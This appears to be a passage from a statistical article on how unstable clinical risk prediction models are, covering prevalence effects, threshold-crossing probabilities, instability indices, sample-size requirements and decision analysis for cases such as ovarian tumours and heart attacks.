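The 50% includes every image on which at least one copy disagreed, so this share tends to rise as researchers train more copies. Two randomly chosen copies of the ultrasound network disagreed on only 11% of the images. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also reports values of up to about 50% for ambiguity, usually defined as the share of cases where at least one competing model changes the prediction. Such figures measure how many people could get a different result from some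 model in the set, whereas the pairwise rate of 11% measures how often replacing one model with another would change a result.

The chest X-ray networks in the same study had an AUROC of about 0.90. Two copies of one of them gave different labels in only 2.7% of cases, though even the best copy was wrong in about 16%. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, under certain conditions, two independently trained networks should disagree about as often as each is wrong. These copies disagreed only a sixth as often, so most of their mistakes must have been the same. They were far from independent, since they shared nearly all their starting weights and were trained for a single pass through the same images. Networks that start from entirely random weights might disagree more.

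## How a common event widens the spread

Estimated risks varied far less between the chest X-ray networks for emphysema than between the ovarian cancer models. The studies differ in many ways, but one reason is that emphysema was rare in the X-rays, while almost half of the women in the ovarian test set had cancer. When an event is common, more patients have risks near the middle of the scale, where a given disagreement between models changes the risk most.

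### From log-odds to risk

Logistic regression first calculates the logarithm of a patient's odds of disease, or log-odds, L. The risk is then

p = 1/(1 + e^(−L))

Refitting the model changes the weights and therefore L. Differentiating shows how far a small change in L moves the risk:

dp/dL = e^(−L)/(1 + e^(−L))² = p(1 − p)

The last step works because 1/(1 + e^(−L)) is p and e^(−L)/(1 + e^(−L)) is 1 − p. An error of s in the log-odds therefore becomes an error of about p(1 − p)s in the risk. Squaring this gives the variance formula that Thomassen and colleagues use for effective sample size.

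For larger errors, finding the limits in log-odds and converting them to risks is more accurate. If a patient's log-odds vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.5, 95% of the values lie within 1.96 × 0.5 = 0.98 of the centre. For a central risk of 0.1, the log-odds are −2.20 and the limits are −3.18 and −1.22, which correspond to risks of 0.04 and 0.23.

| Risk at the centre | p(1 − p) | 95% interval | Width | Upper limit divided by lower |
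|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.45 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.23 | 0.19 | 5.7 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.008 to 0.052 | 0.04 | 6.8 |

The models' log-odds vary by the same amount in all three rows, but the risk interval is about ten times as wide at a risk of 0.5 as at 0.02. This is true whether the variation comes from the training sample, the algorithm or the hospital.

s is not the same for every patient. In Miller and Blume's simulation with 500 training patients, the 95% range for logistic regression was 0.26 wide at true risks of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.10 wide at risks below 0.1. These widths would have differed more if s were constant. Log-odds are usually less certain for patients with predictor values far from the average, who tend to have the extreme risks.

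### How many patients have middling risks

Prevalence largely determines how many patients are near the middle of the scale. We can calculate this by assuming that a model's scores follow one bell curve in patients with the disease and another in patients without it. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and their means are d apart.

If we pick one patient from each group, the difference between their scores has mean d and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. An AUROC of 0.92 requires d/√2 = 1.405, so d = 1.99.

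The next step converts scores to risks. By Bayes' rule, a patient's log-odds are the log-odds of the prevalence plus the logarithm of the ratio between the heights of the two curves at the patient's score. With prevalence π and a score x measured from the mean of the healthy group,

L = ln(π/(1 − π)) + dx − d²/2

The log-odds therefore also follow a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of d = 1.99. The mean is ln(π/(1 − π)) + 1.97 for patients with the disease and ln(π/(1 − π)) − 1.97 for those without it, since d²/2 is 1.97.

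We can now count the patients with a risk between 0.2 and 0.8, which means log-odds between −1.39 and 1.39. At a prevalence of 0.4, the two means are 1.57 and −2.38. The interval contains 39.5% of the patients with the disease and 28.0% of those without it, so the overall share is

0.4 × 0.395 + 0.6 × 0.280 = 0.33

At a prevalence of 0.02, the means fall to −1.92 and −5.87, and the interval contains 34.6% of the patients with the disease but only 1.2% of the others:

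0.02 × 0.346 + 0.98 × 0.012 = 0.02

The table repeats the calculation for other prevalences, with the AUROC fixed at 0.92. The last two columns give the average width of the 95% interval if every patient's log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Prevalence | Share of all patients with a risk of 0.2 to 0.8 | Share of patients with the disease | Average 95% range, all patients | Average 95% range, patients with the disease |
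|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34% | 34% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 33% | 39% | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 22% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 51% | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.02 | 2% | 35% | 0.03 | 0.22 |

A standard deviation of 0.5 is realistic for a small study. The preferred ovarian cancer model, trained on 400 patients, also had a mean range of 0.22 in a test set where 49% of the women had cancer.

The average range falls from 0.22 to 0.03 as the disease becomes rarer, but among patients who have the disease it is 0.22 at both ends of the table and wider in between. The overall average falls because nearly everyone is healthy when the disease is rare, and most healthy people have risks close to zero. Patients with the disease, whom the model is meant to find, have symptoms and test results that raise their risks towards the middle of the scale.

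The effect reverses above a prevalence of 0.5, because p(1 − p) is the same for a risk of 0.98 as for a risk of 0.02. At a prevalence of 0.98, the average range would again be 0.03, and the healthy minority would have the wide ranges. A model for death and a model for survival therefore have the same spread, even if 7% of patients die and 93% survive.

These figures are based on scores that follow bell curves. Real scores can be skewed or clustered, which would change the share of middling risks even if the AUROC and prevalence stayed the same.

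### The two tests when the disease is rare

The example with two equally good tests shows the same effect without bell curves. Each test still has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9, but now only 2% of patients have the disease, so among 10,000 patients, 200 have it and 9,800 do not.

| Test A | Test B | With disease | Without disease | Risk from A alone | Risk from B alone | Risk from both tests |
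|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 162 | 98 | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.623 |
| Positive | Negative | 18 | 882 | 0.155 | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| Negative | Positive | 18 | 882 | 0.002 | 0.155 | 0.020 |
| Negative | Negative | 2 | 7,938 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |

A positive result on test A gives a risk of 180/1,160, or 0.155, and a negative result gives 20/8,840, or 0.002. Each model's AUROC is still 0.90, and the tests still give opposite results in 1,800 patients, or 18%. But the two estimates for each of those patients now differ by 0.15, compared with 0.79 at a prevalence of 0.4.

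The disagreement in log-odds has not changed. Each result still multiplies or divides the odds of disease by nine, so the odds from one model are 81 times the odds from the other at any prevalence. When the starting odds are 2 to 98, even multiplying them by nine leaves a fairly low risk.

### Absolute and relative uncertainty

When the disease is rare, the gap is smaller (0.15 rather than 0.79), but the higher value, 0.155, is 69 times the lower value, 0.002. When the disease is common, 0.857 is only 12 times 0.069. Relative uncertainty therefore grows as the disease becomes rarer. Dividing the error p(1 − p)s by the risk p gives a relative error of (1 − p)s, which is 0.5s at a risk of 0.5 and almost s at a risk of 0.02. For the same reason, the ratio of the upper limit to the lower limit in the first table rises from 2.7 to 6.8.

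Effective sample size also shows this. With s = 0.5, the formula 1/[s²p(1 − p)] gives 16 patients at a risk of 0.5 and 204 at a risk of 0.02. Only about four of those 204 patients would have the disease, so an estimate based on them is less reliable than it sounds.

A small average error can therefore be large compared with the risks themselves. Riley and Collins fitted an ordinary logistic regression to 300 heart attack patients from GUSTO-I, of whom 21 died. The average MAPE was 0.03, almost half the average risk of 0.07.

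The same problem affects sample-size guidance. In *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, Riley, Ensor and colleagues work through an example in which about 5% of women have pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. With 30 candidate parameters, 544 women are enough to keep the average error in the estimated risks to 0.05, which is as large as the average risk itself.

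A model could meet this target without using any predictors. An existing pre-eclampsia model had an AUROC of 0.71. If we assume scores follow bell curves that produce this AUROC, giving every woman a risk of 0.05 would result in an average error of only about 0.03. Riley and colleagues' full procedure avoids this problem because it also limits overfitting, which tends to make a model's risks too extreme in new patients. Limiting overfitting raises the required sample to 5,249 women.

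Whether absolute or relative uncertainty matters more depends on the decision. A range from 0.008 to 0.052 is unimportant if doctors act at a risk of 0.5, but it matters if they act at 0.02.

### Fewer cases in the same sample

The calculations so far kept s constant while the prevalence changed. In a real study with a fixed number of patients, a rarer disease leaves fewer cases to learn from, so s grows.

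The simplest model has no predictors and gives every patient the same risk, which is the observed share of patients with the disease. With n patients and a true share of π, the standard error of the observed share is √(π(1 − π)/n). Dividing by π(1 − π) converts this standard error to the log-odds scale, where it is 1/√(nπ(1 − π)).

With 400 patients and a prevalence of 0.5, the standard error is 0.10 in log-odds and 0.025 in risk. At a prevalence of 0.02, the study would have only eight cases, and the standard error would rise to 0.36 in log-odds but fall to 0.007 in risk. The standard error in risk would then be 3.6 times smaller than at a prevalence of 0.5. It would be about 13 times smaller if the standard error in log-odds had stayed at 0.10.

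Riley and colleagues use this standard error to calculate how many patients a study needs to estimate the overall risk to within 0.05. The study needs 385 patients at a prevalence of 0.5, 246 at 0.2 and 139 at 0.1. A rarer event needs fewer patients only because the permitted error stays at 0.05.

### Simulations that varied the prevalence

Two simulation studies tested whether the same pattern holds for models with predictors. In *Sample size for binary logistic prediction models*, van Smeden, Moons and colleagues set the share of patients with the event at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 or 1/16. They combined these shares with different numbers of predictors, sample sizes and AUROCs (0.65 to 0.85) into 4,032 scenarios and generated 5,000 training datasets for each. They knew each simulated patient's true risk, so their MAPE measures how far predictions fall from that risk, rather than from an original model's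 estimate.

They fixed the number of events per predictor, so the datasets with rare events contained more patients. To separate the effect of prevalence from the effect of sample size, they fitted a regression to the results. For ordinary logistic regression, MAPE was roughly proportional to

prevalence^0.31 × n^(−0.53)

If the sample size stays the same, raising the prevalence from 1/16 to 1/2 therefore multiplies the average error by about 1.9. Cutting the number of patients to 30% would increase the error by about as much. The model without predictors gives a similar factor, 2.1. The exponent for prevalence was between 0.29 and 0.36 for all nine modelling methods in the study, including ridge regression and the lasso.

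Relative to the prevalence, however, the error was about four times as large at 1/16 as at 1/2. At a fixed sample size, the AUROC also fell further below its best possible value when events were rare, and the calibration slope moved further from 1, as we would expect if the log-odds were less certain.

In *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models* (2024), Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues tested formulas based partly on that work, at prevalences of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The table shows how many patients the formulas require for a model with 12 predictors. The first column of sample sizes comes from putting a fixed error of 0.05 into the MAPE formula, and the other two are the study's own figures. The last column is for an AUROC of 0.75 and a target average calibration slope of 0.9.

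| Prevalence | Average error of 0.05 | Average error of one-tenth of the prevalence | Limited overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 320 | 6,230 | 1,390 |
| 0.3 | About 550 | 1,400 | 620 |
| 0.5 | About 700 | 700 | 520 |

Achieving the same absolute error takes fewer than half as many patients at a prevalence of 0.1 as at 0.5, but achieving the same relative error takes almost nine times as many. Pavlou and colleagues suggest that the permitted error should arguably depend on the prevalence.

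The sample sizes needed to limit overfitting support the explanation based on log-odds. Multiplying each by its π(1 − π) gives 125, 130 and 130, so limiting overfitting requires nearly the same nπ(1 − π) in all three cases. This quantity also determines the uncertainty of the log-odds in the model without predictors.

The formula for MAPE was less accurate for models with a high AUROC, but a rarer event still required many more patients for the same relative error. In simulations at an AUROC of 0.85, limiting the error to one-tenth of the prevalence took about 5,660 patients at a prevalence of 0.1 and 530 at 0.5.

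Together, these simulations are good evidence that a common event increases the average absolute error (MAPE). They are less informative about individual patients, because MAPE averages the error over all patients.

### What this means for the heart attack and ovarian cancer results

Only 7% of the patients in GUSTO-I died, so most had risks far below 0.5, and a higher risk was usually closer to 0.5. Riley and Collins found that MAPE rose with the estimated risk in a lasso model trained on 752 of these patients. The average MAPE was 0.027 for women and 0.017 for men. They suggest that the difference may be because the model gave women slightly higher risks, with odds of death 1.15 times those of men with the same values for the other predictors.

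That difference in odds can explain only a small part of the gap. It would raise p(1 − p) by at most 15%, but the women's MAPE was almost 60% higher. Women may also have differed from men in age or other predictors, or the sample may have included fewer of them.

The ovarian cancer study cannot show the effect of prevalence directly, because Barreñada and colleagues did not vary it experimentally. They do list the high prevalence as a limitation that widens the ranges. Their supplement lists 378 malignant tumours among the 1,022 Leuven women available for training (37%, as in the article), 239 among 1,048 in Malmö (23%) and 576 among 1,131 in Rome (51%). The training populations differed, but the test set was always the same.

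The bell-curve calculation gives a rough idea of how much the high prevalence contributed. With an AUROC of 0.92 and a prevalence of 0.5, a mean range of 0.39 requires the log-odds to vary between models with a standard deviation of about 0.9. If they varied as much at a prevalence of 0.02, the mean range would be about 0.07, though it would still be about 0.4 for women who had cancer.

Even these figures may be too low for a small study of a rare cancer. With 400 training patients and a prevalence of 0.02, developers would have about eight cancers to estimate the preferred model's ten parameters from, so its log-odds would be much less certain. Barreñada and colleagues also point out that the narrower ranges of a rare event can still affect decisions if the threshold falls within them.

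## When unstable estimates change the decision

A patient's risk estimates can differ between models without changing what the doctor recommends. *Predicting 5-year-olds mental health at birth* gives the example of a child with an estimated risk of 0.3 and a 95% range from 0.22 to 0.41. The study counted risks above 0.08 as high, so the child was at high risk anywhere in that range. But the woman with the ovarian tumour had ten bootstrap estimates between 0.05 and 0.36, and two of them, 0.05 and 0.08, were below the referral threshold of 0.1. A doctor using either of those models would not refer her.

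### Three measures of disagreement

Suppose 100 models estimate a patient's risk, and 30 of them put it at or above the threshold. Barreñada and colleagues define decision uncertainty as the share of models that disagree with the majority, so it is 0.30 for this patient. It can't exceed 0.5, or one third if there are only three models.

Miller and Blume's decision flip rate is the share of model pairs whose recommendations for a patient differ. The 100 models form 4,950 pairs, and the recommendations differ in 30 × 70 = 2,100 of them, so the rate is 0.42. With many models, the flip rate is close to 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of models at or above the threshold. It is therefore up to twice as high as the decision uncertainty for the same patient.

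Riley and Collins compare the bootstrap models with the original model, which doctors would use. Their classification instability index is the share of bootstrap models that give a different recommendation from the original. For this patient, 30 of the 100 bootstrap models put the risk above the threshold and 70 put it below. The index is therefore 0.30 if the original model puts the risk below the threshold and 0.70 if it puts the risk above.

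An index above 0.5 means that most refitted models classify the patient differently from the original model. Ruiz and colleagues found an index this high for 6 of the 49 patients in their acromegaly study, where the average index was 0.263.

The same patient can therefore have a value of 0.30, 0.42 or 0.70 depending on the measure, so readers should check which one a study uses before comparing its results with another's. Decision uncertainty suits a collection of models when none is clearly preferred, and the flip rate suits a hospital that may replace one model with another. The instability index is the most useful of the three for judging a particular model.

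### The chance of crossing the threshold

A simple formula shows which patients are likely to get different recommendations. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a patient's log-odds follow a bell curve and calculates how much of the curve lies on the other side of the threshold.

Let p be the risk at the centre of the curve, t the threshold and s the standard deviation of the log-odds between models. Write logit p for the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If p is above t, a model puts the patient below the threshold when its log-odds are more than logit p − logit t below the centre. That distance is (logit p − logit t)/s standard deviations. The same reasoning works in the other direction when p is below t, so

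Chance of crossing = Φ(−|logit p − logit t|/s)

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The table uses a threshold of 0.1 and s = 0.5.

| Risk at the centre | 95% interval | Width | Chance of crossing 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.04 | Under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.12 | 0.10 | 7% |
| 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.16 | 31% |
| 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.27 | 0.22 | 34% |
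| 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.40 | 0.31 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.45 | Under 0.001% |

The patient with an estimated risk of 0.5 has the widest interval in the table, but their estimate almost never crosses the threshold. The patient with an estimated risk of 0.12 has an interval half as wide, yet their estimate crosses the threshold about a third of the time.

For the woman with the ovarian tumour, the log-odds of the ten bootstrap estimates have a standard deviation of 0.71. With p = 0.15, the formula gives a 26% chance of crossing the threshold, and two of the ten models did cross it. A developer who has the bootstrap estimates should count how many cross the threshold instead of using the formula, because the estimates may not follow a bell curve or centre on the original estimate. For example, the formula can never give more than 50%, so it could not have identified the six acromegaly patients.

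A patient whose risk is exactly at the threshold has a 50% chance of crossing it, however small s is. A larger training sample narrows the range of risks around the threshold where the chance of crossing exceeds 10%. With s = 0.5, that range is 0.055 to 0.174. Reducing s to 0.1 takes about 25 times as many patients and narrows the range to 0.089 to 0.112.

Miller and Blume's simulations show the same pattern with a threshold of about 0.53. For patients with a true risk of 0.2 to 0.3, the two-layer neural network trained on 500 patients had an average 95% range of 0.41, but its flip rate was only 2%. Logistic regression trained on 5,000 patients had a range of 0.08 for patients with a true risk of 0.4 to 0.5, yet its flip rate was 10%. In the GUSTO-I heart attack data, much of the variation in the networks' estimates was also far above the threshold of 0.07, so it did not change decisions.

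Changing the treatment threshold can matter as much as changing the model. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes from three yes-or-no variables. One group of patients has a risk of 13%. If researchers trained the model on 453 people, there would be about a 5% chance that these patients' estimated risk fell below a treatment threshold of 6%. If the treatment were expensive or had serious side effects, doctors might prefer a threshold of 20%. There would then be an 18% chance that the estimate was above the threshold, although the range of estimates is the same. Training the model on 1,224 people would reduce that chance to about 7%.

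By contrast, a 95% interval no wider than 0.1 for every patient would require 9,126 people. The number is this large because of patients with a risk of 0.49. With 453 people, their interval would run from 0.28 to 0.70, which is wide but entirely above both thresholds.

### Why narrow ranges are not enough when the disease is rare

Risk estimates for rare diseases usually span a narrow range, but doctors often act on low risks when the disease is serious. The deep vein thrombosis study, for example, used a threshold of 0.02. A patient with a risk of 0.025 and s = 0.5 has a 95% interval only 0.05 wide, from 0.01 to 0.06, yet about 32% of models would put the patient below the threshold and change the recommendation.

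The two single-test models are another example. At a prevalence of 0.02, when a patient's tests disagree, one model gives a risk of 0.155 and the other gives 0.002. A threshold of 0.1 lies between these values, so the models lead to opposite decisions for 18% of patients, as they did at a prevalence of 0.4.

With a threshold of 0.5, both models would lead to the same decision for every patient, which is to do nothing, because neither gives a risk above 0.155. That includes the 260 patients in 10,000 who are positive on both tests, whose actual risk is 0.623. This group contains 162 of the 200 patients with the disease. Low decision uncertainty therefore doesn't show that the decisions are good.

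The total amount of disagreement depends on how many patients have risks near the threshold. For small s, the average chance of crossing is about 0.8 × s × f, where f is the density of patients at the threshold, measured per unit of log-odds. (The 0.8 comes from adding up the crossing formula over all distances from the threshold, which gives 2s/√(2π).)

In the bell-curve example with an AUROC of 0.92 and a prevalence of 0.02, about 12% of patients fall within a band one unit of log-odds wide around a threshold of 0.02. With s = 0.5, the average chance of crossing is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.12, or about 5%. The table gives slightly more exact results for three thresholds.

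| Threshold | Prevalence 0.4 (average 95% range 0.21) | Prevalence 0.02 (average 95% range 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 0.2% |

The average range is seven times as wide for the common disease as for the rare one. But about as many recommendations change for the rare disease at a threshold of 0.02 as for the common disease at a threshold of 0.5.

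More real patients may be near the threshold than the bell curves suggest. For the ovarian cancer test set, the same calculation gives an average of about 4%. Barreñada and colleagues found 6% when only the training sample of 400 varied, and 11% to 12% when everything varied.

### How often refitting changes the recommendation

A classification instability plot shows each patient's instability index against their original risk estimate. In a stable model, the points form a narrow peak at the decision threshold and are close to zero elsewhere. A broad peak means that even patients whose estimated risks are some distance from the threshold could easily have received a different recommendation.

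Riley and colleagues drew this plot for the two heart attack models in their article on the "multiverse" of models, using a threshold of 0.1. For the model trained on all 40,830 patients, the index was small except very close to the threshold. For the model trained on 500, some patients with an estimated risk of 0.2, twice the threshold, had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below it in another model. By the crossing formula, this corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.0 in the log-odds, which is plausible for a model based on only 35 deaths.

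Pate and colleagues measured the same thing in cardiovascular models, using the 10% threshold that British guidelines set for statins. They counted how often models built on smaller samples gave a risk below 10% to patients whose risk was 14–15% according to a model built on the whole population.

| Size of each training sample | Chance of falling below 10% | Median net benefit for women |
|---|---|---|
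| About 1,400 (minimum from a sample-size formula) | 26.9% | 0.020 |
| 2,954 women or 2,297 men (ten events per predictor) | 16.2% | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 0.021 |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.022 |
| 100,000 | Under 0.01% | 0.022 |

With the smallest samples, more than a quarter of these patients would miss out on a statin recommendation, but the median net benefit was only 0.002 lower than with the largest samples.

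One reason is that wrong decisions near the threshold reduce net benefit only slightly on average. At a threshold t, treating a patient with risk p adds p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t) to the total net benefit, before dividing by the number of patients. At a risk of 0.145 and a threshold of 0.1, this equals 0.05, or one-twentieth of a detected case. At the threshold, it is zero. A missed treatment would lose more net benefit for patients with much higher risks, but their estimates rarely cross the threshold.

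Sample size has a similar effect on a model for kidney injury in intensive care. In their study of sample size, Riley and colleagues calculated each patient's probability of being placed on the wrong side of a 10% risk threshold. The average probability was 13% with 511 training patients, the minimum sample size under the usual criteria, and 2.2% with 20,413. These figures cover only estimation uncertainty in a logistic regression with fixed predictors, so they would probably be higher if the developers also had to choose the predictors.

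### Checking a model's decisions

Developers should choose the threshold on clinical grounds before they look at instability. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking clinicians how many unnecessary interventions they would accept to find one case. If they would accept 16, the threshold is 1/(1 + 16), or about 6%. In the ovarian tumour data they used, a threshold of 31% misclassified the fewest patients, but choosing a threshold this way counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad. The chosen threshold would also vary from sample to sample, so a patient's recommendation could change even if the risk estimate stayed the same.

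Van Calster and colleagues raise the same objection to the Youden index, a common criterion that picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. The index weights the two equally, which is almost never right in medicine, and implies that the best threshold is the prevalence. Miller and Blume's threshold of 0.07 for the heart attack data matches the 7% of patients who died, so their flip rates may not apply to a decision with a different balance of harms.

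Fixing the threshold first also prevents developers from choosing one that makes the model look stable. In the bell-curve example with a prevalence of 0.02, raising the threshold from 0.02 to 0.5 cuts the average chance of crossing from 4.9% to 0.2%, but it would leave many more patients with the disease untreated.

The next step is to refit the model on bootstrap samples, calculate every patient's instability index and draw the classification instability plot. Pate and colleagues suggest setting a limit, such as a maximum chance of crossing the threshold for patients whose estimated risk is at least a certain distance from it. They don't specify either number, and developers should agree on both with clinicians in advance. No model could meet a limit that applied to every patient, because patients at the threshold always have about a 50% chance of crossing it.

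It can be hard to see from the plot how many patients are affected, since thousands of points may overlap. The average index gives the expected share of patients whose recommendation would change if a refitted model replaced the original. It also helps to count the patients whose index is above, say, 0.2, and to plot the distribution of risks, which Van Calster and colleagues recommend for any model.

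In the foot ulcer example, Riley and colleagues consider 453 people enough for a threshold of 6%, because most patients' estimated risks would rarely cross it. But 11.5% of the patients have a risk of 6.3%, just above the threshold, so their recommendation would be nearly random. Riley and colleagues regard such uncertainty as inevitable without an extremely large sample.

Developers should also calculate the average chance of being on the wrong side of the threshold within subgroups. When Riley and colleagues added ethnicity to the kidney injury model and assumed a training sample of 795, this average was 19% for Asian patients and 10% for white patients. The overall average of 11% hid this difference because most of the patients were white.

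Modelling choices can also change treatment decisions. Pate and colleagues compared cardiovascular models and estimated that 3.8 million patients in England could be wrongly classified as needing statins, depending on the model. Most of that estimate came from the calendar-year trend, which developers can correct for.

Finally, developers should repeat the analysis for the whole range of reasonable thresholds, such as the 0.05 to 0.4 that clinicians gave for ADNEX. At 0.05, the woman with the ovarian tumour would be referred under all ten bootstrap models, and at 0.4 under none. At 0.1, two of the ten models lead to a different decision from the original estimate of 0.15, and at 0.2 three do. Her recommendation is therefore stable only for doctors whose thresholds are at either end of the range.

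The range of thresholds also shows which parts of the plot doctors can ignore. Riley and Collins use the example of patients who have had a blood clot in a vein and may develop another. Suggested risk thresholds for continuing treatment lie between about 0.03 and 0.20, so moderate variation among risks above 0.5 is unlikely to change the decision.

Riley and Collins also recommend plotting the net benefit of every bootstrap model against the threshold. They did this for a heart attack model trained on 300 patients. At thresholds up to 0.2, every bootstrap model had a higher net benefit than treating nobody, but between 0.3 and 0.5 some had a lower one. It is easy to do better than treating nobody at low thresholds, because treating everybody can do so too. They therefore suggest comparing each model with whichever of the two policies is better at that threshold.

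## Whether and how the uncertainty should affect care

The woman with the ovarian tumour has an estimated risk of 0.15, with bootstrap estimates ranging from 0.05 to 0.36. Her doctor has no better model available and has to decide during the appointment whether to refer her. Researchers disagree about how much that range should influence the decision and whether the doctor should tell her about it.

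### Acting on the average risk

*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a statistician who has to catch a train and can take either of two buses to the station. Past journeys suggest that the downtown bus arrives in time on 70% of trips and the crosstown bus on 67%. The difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.6), but the statistician should still take the downtown bus, because the only alternative to picking the likelier bus is to toss a coin. A doctor who can't postpone a decision should likewise choose the option with the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. The uncertainty is a reason to collect more data for future decisions.

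Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, apply this argument to a patient whose risk is uncertain. With B again as the benefit of treating a real case and C as the harm of treating a healthy person, the expected gain from treatment at a risk of p is

pB − (1 − p)C = p(B + C) − C

The gain from treatment is linear in p, so averaging it over all the plausible values of p gives the same answer as putting the average p into the formula. Treatment is therefore worthwhile if the average risk is at least the decision threshold, C/(B + C), however wide the range of plausible values.

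The woman's ten bootstrap estimates average 0.17, so her doctor should refer her at a threshold of 0.1. Counting how many estimates are above the threshold can lead to the wrong decision. If 70 of 100 equally credible models give a patient a risk of 0.05 and the other 30 give 0.30, most estimates are below the threshold. But the average of all 100 is 0.125, so referral is the better choice.

The average is usually not the number that a model reports. A logistic regression reports the risk at the centre of the patient's log-odds, and because the conversion from log-odds to risk is curved, the average risk is closer to 0.5. Sadatsafavi and Riley use an approximation by MacKay:

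Average risk ≈ 1/(1 + e^(−L/√(1 + πs²/8)))

Here L is the patient's log-odds, s is their standard deviation between models and π is the constant 3.14. With the woman's s of 0.71, an estimated risk of 0.15 becomes an average of 0.17, and one of 0.09 becomes 0.108. Because the spread raises the average, a doctor who acts only on the average would refer a patient whose reported risk is 0.09.

Sadatsafavi and Riley repeatedly trained models on 250, 500 or 1,000 GUSTO-I patients. With 250 patients and a threshold of 0.02, ordinary logistic regression did worse than treating everyone. Using each patient's average risk made it better than treating everyone, and helped as much as training the original model on about 520 patients would have. The gain was smaller for models that already shrink their weights, and with 1,000 patients it was small for every method.

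Riley and colleagues give an example in which averaging reverses a decision. A man wants a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer is at least 0.05. The fitted equation puts his risk at 0.051, but his bootstrap estimates average 0.047, which is below his threshold. The example is less convincing than it looks, because MacKay's formula would raise a low risk. The bootstrap average is lower only because the estimates centre on 0.043 instead of 0.051. Overfitting could explain this, since it makes low risks too low each time the model is refitted. But then the original 0.051 would probably be too low as well, and the man should have the biopsy.

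### What the argument assumes

The average is only as good as the models it includes. If a hospital bootstraps a model based only on test B, for example, the average leaves out the information from test A. The argument also assumes that the threshold reflects this patient's own view of the harms and the patient doesn't mind how uncertain the risk estimate is. Some people would find an uncertain risk of 0.12 more worrying than a well-established one.

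Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2021), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, name two further conditions for a hospital deciding whether to adopt a model. The hospital must be neutral about risk, and it must be able to recover what it spent on introducing the model if it later abandons it. Neither is realistic, because patients and the public tend to care more about avoiding harm than about gaining an equal benefit, and a hospital can't recover the cost of rewriting its guidelines and record system. Both are reasons to wait for better evidence when a model is very uncertain.

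Waiting for stronger evidence can also harm patients. Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical prostate cancer model, tested on 600 men, that would spare 9 of every 100 men a biopsy at a threshold of 10%, after allowing for missed cancers. The difference in net benefit between using the model and biopsying everyone falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). At a threshold of 5%, even a study of 250,000 men would probably not show a significant difference. If doctors insisted on significance, men would keep having unnecessary biopsies while researchers tried to recruit more patients than they feasibly could.

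### What better information is worth

If uncertainty is a reason to seek more information, someone has to judge whether the information is worth its cost. Sadatsafavi and colleagues calculate the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), the average net benefit lost because nobody knows the correct model:

EVPI = net benefit of the correct model − net benefit of the best current option

The best current option is to use the proposed model, treat everyone or treat no one, whichever has the highest expected net benefit. Since the correct model is unknown, the researchers treat the risks from each of 1,000 bootstrap models in turn as the truth, calculate the net benefit of every option, and average each option's results.

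This was tried on 1,000 patients from GUSTO-I, with a lasso model for death within 30 days and a risk threshold of 2% for more aggressive treatment. A 2% threshold means accepting up to 49 unnecessary treatments to treat one patient who would die.

| Option | Expected net benefit | Gain over treating everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.0478 | 0 |
| Proposed model | 0.0484 | 0.0006 |
| Correct model | 0.0489 | 0.0011 |

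The expected loss from uncertainty (the EVPI) is 0.0005, almost as much as the model gains. Multiplied by 49, the proposed model's gain is equivalent to avoiding about three unnecessary treatments per 100 patients without missing any deaths, and the correct model's gain is equivalent to avoiding about five. The proposed model had a 27% chance of being worse than the better of the two simple policies.

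On these figures, a hospital should use the model now because it has the highest expected net benefit of the available options. Researchers should also consider collecting more data. If 100,000 patients a year had heart attacks, an EVPI of 0.0005 would mean that perfect information was worth as much as correctly treating 50 more of the patients who would die. With all 40,830 GUSTO-I patients, the EVPI fell below 0.00001.

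The "correct" model in this calculation is the best one that uses the same predictors. The EVPI therefore excludes the value of adding a new blood test and the losses that occur when a hospital's patients differ from those in the trial.

A doctor can use the same reasoning to decide whether another test is worth doing for a patient. In the two-test example with a prevalence of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.1, a patient who is positive on test A has a risk of 0.857. Test B would change that to 0.982 or 0.400, and the doctor would treat in either case, so the second test has no value for this decision. A patient who is negative on A has a risk of 0.069 and would go untreated. Of 580 such patients, test B would identify 90 with a risk of 0.4. Treating each of them adds (0.4 − 0.1)/0.9, or 0.33, of a detected case, which averages 0.05 of a case across the 580 tested. Test B is worth doing for these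 patients if its harm and cost per patient are less than one-twentieth of the value of detecting a case.

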